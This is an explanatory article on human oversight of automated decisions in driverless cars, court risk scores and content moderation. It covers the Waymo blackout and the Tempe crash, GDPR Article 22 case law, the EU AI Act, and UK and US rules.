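# Human oversight of automated decisions in driving, courts and content moderation

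## What machines decide on roads, in courts and on platforms

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person a part in, or power over, the outcomes that computer systems produce for other people. A decision counts as automated here whether the system produces it alone or with some human involvement. The overseer may have to approve each outcome before it takes effect, may watch the system and step in, or may review an outcome after someone complains. Legislators and courts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States now require at least one of these kinds of oversight in many settings. Roads, courtrooms and online platforms are useful to compare because they differ so much in the rights at stake, the time available and the number of decisions.

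### Three decisions

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point that afternoon and evening. When a car comes to a dark signal, its software builds a three-dimensional picture of the street from camera images and other sensor data, as Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows. The software then makes the car go, wait or pull over. Waymo's engineers programmed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the software also sends a question to remote staff, and the car stands still until someone replies.

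Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 p.m., though, the cars sent questions faster than staff could answer them, and some waited at intersections for a reply. Cars in the area stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Waymo told the regulator that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates the delays caused by dark signals by an unknown amount.

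The right at stake is life and bodily safety, for passengers and anyone else in the street. There is hardly any time to correct a mistake, since a car that misjudges cross traffic may hit it a second or two later, and a collision can't be undone. A needless stop is easier to put right, and over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving off by itself, but it can still do harm. Wang reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) that at a city hearing in March 2026 a supervisor pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. The volume of decisions is large and growing. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's driverless rides in California in September 2026 at 1,528,823, or about 51,000 a day, and every ride involves many decisions about when to go and when to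 wait.

A judge sentencing a defendant may find a risk score in the file, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or offend again. Programs produce these scores by comparing a person's criminal record and other personal details with data on past offenders, and they give the result as a number or a band such as "low" or "high". The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned a commercial program named COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use the score but left them free to reject parts of it. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a study by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price of how the law places people in automated systems, quotes that passage of the ruling.

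In court, a defendant's liberty and right to a fair trial are at stake. Each score concerns one defendant at one hearing, and decisions are much less urgent than on the road because a judge can adjourn and ask for more information. Errors are still hard to undo, because a higher court can shorten a sentence but cannot give back months already served. Some errors are never discovered, since a defendant jailed on the basis of a high score has no chance to prove the forecast wrong.

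On a platform, the decision often starts with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here permitted and forbidden. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a mother breastfeeding, a kind of picture that Facebook's moderation rules banned in 2012, according to one press account. The classifier processes the image, and the platform's software may add signals such as the number of complaints from other users. The software then leaves the post up, takes it down or puts it in a queue for a person to review. The decision affects the user's freedom of expression and access to a service they may need for work or friendships.

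Moderators have to judge a photograph quickly because of the volume of posts, not because of a physical deadline. According to Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), the outsourced workers who checked posts for Facebook in the 2010s typically had a few seconds for each item, and low-paid moderators in the Philippines dealt with thousands of cases a day. The platform can easily restore a removed post, but a post about tonight's demonstration is of little use if it reappears next week.

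### Who acts, and when

A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. Sentencing works this way, since no score sends anyone to prison until a judge passes sentence. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in or stop it, but the system carries on if nobody does. This is the main arrangement in driving, and the plainest example is a driver watching the road while the car steers itself. Platforms rely mainly on review on request, in which a person looks at a decision again after the affected user complains, usually when the post is already gone.

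Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. A system that needs a person's approval does nothing, while the output of a system that gives a person a few seconds to object stands, even though the two look close on a scale of automation.

The terms describe decisions more than machines, and one car can involve several of them. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car needs a person's confirmation to change lanes (a gate), picks its own route unless the person overrides it (a switch), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere, so a person can only adjust the settings beforehand. In San Francisco, nobody had to approve a Waymo's ordinary driving, but when a car stopped at a dark traffic light and sent a request for help, the remote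 worker became a gate. These workers answer requests, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains, and do not watch the cars the rest of the time, so the term "humans on the loop" hardly fits them. In a driverless service, whoever can recall the fleet has the switch.

How much a person in the car must do depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must monitor it constantly. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. A Level 3 system can still issue a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume driving. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, does not need a person to take over. If it cannot continue safely, it brings the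 car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system can drive in all conditions.

Writers use "in the loop" in different ways. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would describe as "on the loop" and people who achieve nothing by being involved. Other scholars reserve the term for people with real influence. "Meaningful human involvement" refers to this narrower idea, in which a person with the time, information and authority to change the outcome takes part in the decision.

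### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers tend to add a person to an automated system without saying what the person should accomplish, so nobody can tell whether the arrangement works. They list nine possible reasons for adding one. Four have little to do with the quality of decisions: a person can slow a system down, keep a job, help users deal with the machine, or merely show that somebody has done something. The other five come up repeatedly in driving, sentencing and moderation.

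The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a program that flagged people for benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. If the two sets of cases were comparable, the reviewers halved the error rate but still left it high. Humans can also correct for biased data and for answers that are sound in general but wrong for the individual, as when a judge departs from a sentencing guideline that omits a mitigating fact.

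A person may also be responsible for stopping a failing system. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the backlog began to build. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said that he had heard emergency vehicles were blocked, called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused the service again in November 2026 after cars got stuck in flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This job requires a view of the whole fleet and the authority to halt it, but no knowledge of any particular intersection.

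Reasons also matter in sentencing, because a defendant who knows why a sentence is as long as it is can decide whether to accept it or how to fight it. Many models cannot give satisfactory reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. If a person explains a decision without understanding the machine's output, the explanation is only a rationalisation after the fact.

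Dignity is the most disputed of the five. On one view, letting a program decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, a "data shadow" in the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's phrase, and having a human decide is in itself a mark of respect. Tal Zarsky, also a legal scholar, calls this view anachronistic. A more modest version holds that the human matters because a human can listen, take account of circumstances and reconsider. An inattentive judge would satisfy the first version but not the second.

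Finally, a person may be there so that somebody answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", blamed for an outcome they could not affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism of British and EU law, arguing that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the person's control, and that blaming the person then creates a scapegoat without improving anything.

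These purposes have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand the machine's output but needs no power to alter it, and someone who is there to take the blame need only be present. A design can also serve one purpose at the expense of another, as with Waymo's confirmation requests. The company introduced them early on, out of caution, as a check on individual errors, and says they worked in smaller outages. But when hundreds of cars met traffic lights that were out within the same few hours, the check itself brought cars to a standstill. As part of its remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

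Crootof and colleagues think that dignity and the need for reasons might justify leaving the judge at the centre of sentencing, even if a program could predict reoffending better than the judge. They regard that as an immense "if". If it were true, anyone who accepted their argument would also have to accept some extra errors.

### When the person adds little

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that a person will make up for whatever a machine does badly. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". One problem with the assumption is that the machine changes how the person thinks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy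 watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the drop, since they were specialists who could read the images themselves.

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's output without examining it. Automation bias is one cause, but people without that bias may also do it because they lack time or because overriding the system feels dangerous. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct.

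Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the outcome. His 2019 article compared self-driving cars, Facebook's content moderation, and police searches of air passengers whom an algorithm had selected from booking records. For cars, he drew on driving studies in which people needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automation and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately again. He argued that when an emergency leaves less time than this, the driver's presence mostly reassures the public and provides someone to hold liable.

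Wagner's account of Facebook is bleaker. Software chose which complaints reached a reviewer, based on factors such as the number of complaints, apparent urgency, press coverage and whether a police officer or judge had complained. The reviewer then had a few seconds to decide, and another algorithm checked the reviewer's consistency. Wagner concluded that Facebook kept people in the system partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. His claim about motive is weaker than his description of the work, because he relied in part on anecdotal reports and acknowledged that the workers may also have done things that software could not yet do.

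Wagner offers seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation. He suspects it more when the person has less time, fewer qualifications, less support or more legal liability, and when the person has to adapt to the system rather than the reverse. He also asks whether the person has all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the decision and regularly do so. Sentencing judges do well on most of these criteria, while Facebook's moderators do badly on nearly all. Drivers have complete authority over the wheel but sometimes no time to use it.

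Regular disagreement is the least reliable of the seven signs. Wagner thinks that a person who almost always agrees with the machine probably lacks agency, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also rarely disagree with it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the machine was wrong and how many of those errors the person caught.

The distinction matters legally because some safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, and a company might avoid them by adding a person who has no influence on the decisions. Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's advice presume that the system is operating on its own and oversee it accordingly.

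## When the general law requires a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is the best-known safeguard that applies only to fully automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, trace the rule to a 1995 directive, whose version was poorly understood, easy to get around and rarely enforced.

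### The test in Article 22

Article 22 applies only to decisions, but the term covers more than formal rulings. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The decision must also have a legal effect on the person, such as the loss of a contract or state benefit, or a "similarly significant" effect. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators issued in 2017 and revised in 2018, signs of a similarly significant effect include lasting changes in a person's circumstances or choices, and exclusion or discrimination. A refused mortgage would normally qualify, but a personalised advertisement would not.

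Most disputes concern the word "solely". Under the regulators' guidelines, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider the relevant data, so a decision that someone routinely signs off is still solely automated.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that someone has to invoke or a ban that applies even if nobody objects. Under a ban, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) breaks the law as soon as it takes the decision. If it were only a right, the decision would be lawful until the person objected, and many people never learn that a machine made the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the regulators, most scholars and two Dutch district courts read it as a ban. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that reading in December 2023.

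The ban has three exceptions. A controller may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable measures". The GDPR does not define these, and EU countries have specified them differently. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

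One scholar has compared the article to Swiss cheese because these holes are so large, but the conditions attached to them have some force. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. Among other violations, the company had relied on the contract exception without putting the required safeguards in place.

Article 22 therefore involves humans in two different ways. A decision with a human in the loop falls outside the ban, while human review on request is a safeguard for automated decisions that are permitted. Lazcoz and de Hert add that the person affected has no right to be told about the human in the loop or to contact them. Someone who receives a refusal letter can't easily tell which of the two regimes applies.

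Article 22 fits content moderation better than driving or the courts. A court would probably not apply it to a driverless car's decision to cross a dark junction, even though that decision can kill. The article concerns decisions about a person based on processing that person's data, and a car brakes for whatever is in the road. Criminal justice falls outside the GDPR, but a 2016 directive on police and criminal justice data contains a similar ban. It allows solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects only where a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A judge who passes sentence in person satisfies this rule unless an automated score effectively determines the sentence. Article 22 can cover content moderation if the removal or restriction is serious enough.

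### How much of a person is enough

The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling, *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), dealt with a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA for the data and reasoning behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the rest as a trade secret and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and she went to court.

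The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. They relied on the German court's finding that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. They also considered that, under the opposite ruling, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could give her none because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

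This is a significant shift, because the score could count as the decision even if an employee at the lender had full authority to approve the loan. A Dutch court had come close to the same point in a 2020 case about SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud. It left open whether Article 22 applied, but found that merely filing a risk report on someone had a significant effect on their private life.

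*SCHUFA* leaves unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below some threshold clearly does, but one that departs from the score in one case out of five can't be sure. Like Wagner's test of regular disagreement, the rate of departure is also of little use when the score is very accurate. The ruling is at most an analogy for criminal courts, because it concerns contracts and the GDPR. If a national court read the 2016 directive the same way, it would have to ask how often judges sentence against the score.

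In the Uber case, the company had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no one at Uber had been meaningfully involved. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, which required two members of a specialist team to agree before the company closed an account. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

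Two people agreeing is a stronger check on paper than one person deciding, but the appeal judges wanted to know what information the two people had and what they could do about it. The judges also put the burden of proof on the company, which matters a great deal because drivers can't see how a risk team works. Under the ruling, a company without evidence of real review will be treated as though its staff rubber-stamped the flags, though this does not prove that Uber's staff did.

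A year later the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to a platform. X had restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, making it harder for other users to find. Its systems had wrongly linked a post about an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material to the material itself. In July 2024 the court held that the restriction was a solely automated decision and that its effect was significant because Mekić used the account professionally. It ordered X to explain the decision. In a separate judgment that month, the court ruled on Mekić's claims under his contract and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

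Professional use affects how widely the ruling applies. A journalist who disappears from search results loses readers and contacts, whereas someone who posts holiday pictures to 40 friends would find it harder to show an effect comparable to a refused loan. Most moderation decisions are probably closer to the second case. This is one ruling by a court of first instance, so courts elsewhere may decide differently.

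### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would have replaced the right and its exceptions with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed in the listed cases. This would have changed little in law if the article was always a ban with exceptions. A more important amendment would have let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

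At present, if a human could make a decision equally effectively, that can count against a claim that automating it is necessary. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, summarised by Turki, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the new wording to the Uber case. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though staff could have done the work. The institute is close to the unions and the exercise is hypothetical, but the conclusion follows fairly directly from the amendment. Drivers would still have had the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

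Large platforms would gain less from the change. They can already argue that no staff could read every post in time, so they can show necessity more easily than a company that deactivates a limited number of accounts.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed their removal from the Council's first compromise text. Part of the proposal later came back. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, restored the language of a right and appears to have kept an explanatory passage under which a controller may automate a decision that a person could also take.

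Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The current Article 22 stays in force until they finish.

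### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 applies to decisions made without a person. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker, and it requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also qualify if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts.

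A system on the Annex III list can still escape if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This exception covers four situations:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
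- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) decides for itself whether its system qualifies. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register systems exempted this way in a public EU database, but Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version, according to the law firm Cooley.

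Annex III lists systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. A score like that of COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, would very probably be high-risk in a European court. Its maker could not use the exception, because scoring a defendant from personal characteristics is profiling. Software that only schedules hearings or removes names from judgments falls outside these categories.

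Annex III does not list content moderation, so the Act's oversight rules do not apply to a platform that removes posts with a classifier, however many it removes. Article 22 and the Digital Services Act may still apply.

The annex covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, but not the vehicles themselves. Vehicles come under type-approval law, under which an authority certifies a model before it goes on sale. The AI Act lists these laws in Section B of Annex I, and almost none of its high-risk rules apply directly to products in that section. However, the Commission must take those rules into account when it writes new technical requirements for automated vehicles. Article 14, the provision on human oversight, can therefore influence what car makers must do, but it does not bind them. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same section so that manufacturers would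 not face two sets of requirements, as Cooley explains.

The Act's oversight duty directly binds only one of the three uses, court tools, which is a little odd because a person already makes every decision there.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

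Article 26 addresses deployers, the organisations that use a system. A court administration with a risk-scoring tool would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk came to light. It would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell defendants that it used the tool in decisions about them. (Rights to an explanation are a separate matter.)

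These duties match several of Wagner's criteria, including qualifications, support and authority. Neither article mentions time, which Facebook's moderators lacked most. A regulator could interpret "effectively" or "support" to include enough time, but a deployer that gives a trained and fully empowered reviewer 20 seconds per case does not obviously violate the wording.

None of this applies to court tools yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. For products under Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. The original Act set that date for systems already on the market before the duties began, so a court that buys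 a new tool in 2028 probably would not get the extra time.

### Britain, Colorado and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions, provided the controller tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A ban like the old one remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, which need explicit consent or a sufficient basis in law.

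In the EU, a platform such as X needs one of the three exceptions before it can fully automate a restriction with significant effects. In Britain it needs only an ordinary lawful ground for using the data, but it must provide the safeguards. Unlike the GDPR, British law defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a controller must consider how far profiling produced the decision, a question close to the one in *SCHUFA*. Ministers can issue regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the standard may change without a new Act of Parliament.

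The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises rules in two American states that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer counts only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision, which is close to the European regulators' standard. As under Article 22, a company can keep its system outside the rules by giving a person real control over the decision.

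Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe the technology's role in plain language. The affected person can then ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". That limit could matter a lot because careful review is expensive.

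A federal court order of April 2026 stops Colorado's attorney general from acting on violations of the state's AI law that occur before a further ruling in a lawsuit. The lawsuit challenges the original law, which SB 26-189 replaced. The order also covers SB 26-189 but does not strike it down.

The California and Colorado rules are aimed mainly at decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat, rather than at driving, sentencing or content moderation. The Legal 500 lists employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare as the areas covered in California. Colorado's original 2024 law had a similar list, plus insurance, legal services and essential government services. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi or a user whose post has been removed has to rely on other laws.

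### Do oversight rules make things worse?

All these laws assume that a competent person with enough authority can catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this assumption is mostly false and that laws built on it do harm. Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including bills, statutes, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools, and sorted them by the kind of human involvement they called for. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and the most demanding required meaningful human input.

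Green reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. Green also argues that when a government adopts such a policy anyway, an agency can answer doubts about a faulty or unfair tool by pointing to the official who has the last word. The tool then stays in use without anyone having addressed the doubts, and the agency and the vendor can shift the blame for errors onto the official. On this view, a judge's freedom to reject a COMPAS score makes the score easier to defend but does not improve it.

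Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting machines decide alone or abandoning algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it was approved. If there were no evidence that people could supervise the algorithm, the agency could not use their supervision to justify it.

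The argument covers only government, and only judgements made when an algorithm produces a particular prediction. It has little bearing on someone who can halt a whole fleet of cars, or on a moderator who restores a post a week later. It is also a weaker objection to Article 22 than it was in 2022, because after *SCHUFA* and the Uber ruling a company can no longer count on a token reviewer to keep it outside the ban. The company may still find an exception that lets it automate openly.

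Defenders of the AI Act can reply more directly that Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just the presence of a person. The Act was still a proposal when Green wrote. Under a literal reading of Article 14, Green's evidence counts against the seller of the system. If people can't effectively supervise a particular risk score, the score fails a legal requirement and should not be on the market, even if judges can ignore it. Article 26 also requires overseers to have training and authority, which the weakest policies in Green's survey did not guarantee.

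The strength of this reply depends on who checks compliance. For most systems in Annex III, including court tools, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The overseers must have the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and for automation bias they must only be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, given the radiologists' results in the mammogram experiment. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to run such an experiment on its own product before selling it, though a strict regulator might ask for one as proof that the oversight is effective.

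Lazcoz and de Hert take a position between the two. They accept that human intervention often fails and that individual rights do little to fix this, but they would keep human intervention as part of an organisation's duty to account for its decisions. They would have organisations use the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data, to show that human review makes a difference. Organisations would do this before introducing the review and throughout the life of the system.

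Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first using them, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. This is close to the first stage of Green's proposal. The second stage is missing, because public bodies only have to notify a regulator of the results and don't need anyone's approval to start using the system.

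## Who must be ready to take over an automated car

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, so the duties of the person in the driver's seat come from UN vehicle regulations, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, and from national traffic law. Under both, those duties depend almost entirely on whether that person still counts as the driver.

### From driver to passenger

At Level 2, the person is the driver, even while the car steers itself. UN Regulation 171, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers these systems and keeps the driver responsible for controlling the car.

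FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives a standard definition of the person who must answer a Level 3 car's takeover requests. This is a qualified person who can respond both to a request and to an obvious failure in the car. They may look away from the road but may not sleep, and they must react to a burst tyre, for example, even if the car gives no signal. They become the driver again when they take back any part of the driving.

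The people in a Level 4 car are passengers, and a drunk or a child can be one.

According to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, a person can change roles several times on one trip, though SAE's standard allows only one role at a time. People can easily lose track of their role. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may look at a phone while nobody watches the road.

Drivers can fail to supervise an automated car even when they know they must. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers at Volvo, 76 people drove on a test track with a very reliable system that they had to supervise. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the system did not respond. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. Many had come to expect that the car would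 deal with the obstacle. Because reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, a camera that checks where a driver is looking would have raised no alarm.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was behind the wheel. The system did the steering and braking, but her job as a supervising driver was to watch the road and step in when needed.

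The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the software labels her "other" and assumes she is stationary |
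| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label changes back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "unknown", and the software plans to steer around an object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the lane, and steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |
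| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

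Another design choice used up most of the remaining time. The prototype had a history of braking hard when there was no danger, so the engineers had made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding. During that second the software checked its finding and the safety driver was supposed to act, but the system did not alert the driver that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with that braking active, and in 17 of them the car did not hit her.

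Vasquez's phone was streaming the television talent show *The Voice*. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the drive, including most of the last six seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact, when the car was still going 39 mph. She told investigators that she was monitoring the system's display.

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. But the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg early enough to avoid hitting her or at least to slow down. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Some months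 earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, and managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown a driver using a phone. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" only partly fits her, because she could have affected the outcome. The criticism applies better to the design of her job, which required one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

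### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 was the first international rule for Level 3 cars. It came into force in January 2021 for motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under it, in Germany in December 2021.

While the system is on, the person must be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and the car keeps checking that they are available to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning, and if there is no response within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if the person leaves the seat or unbuckles.

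More commonly, the system will request a takeover because of the road. If it can foresee the event, such as the end of the motorway, it must send the request early enough for the car to stop before getting there even if nobody responds. For an unforeseen event or a system fault, it must send the request as soon as it detects the problem.

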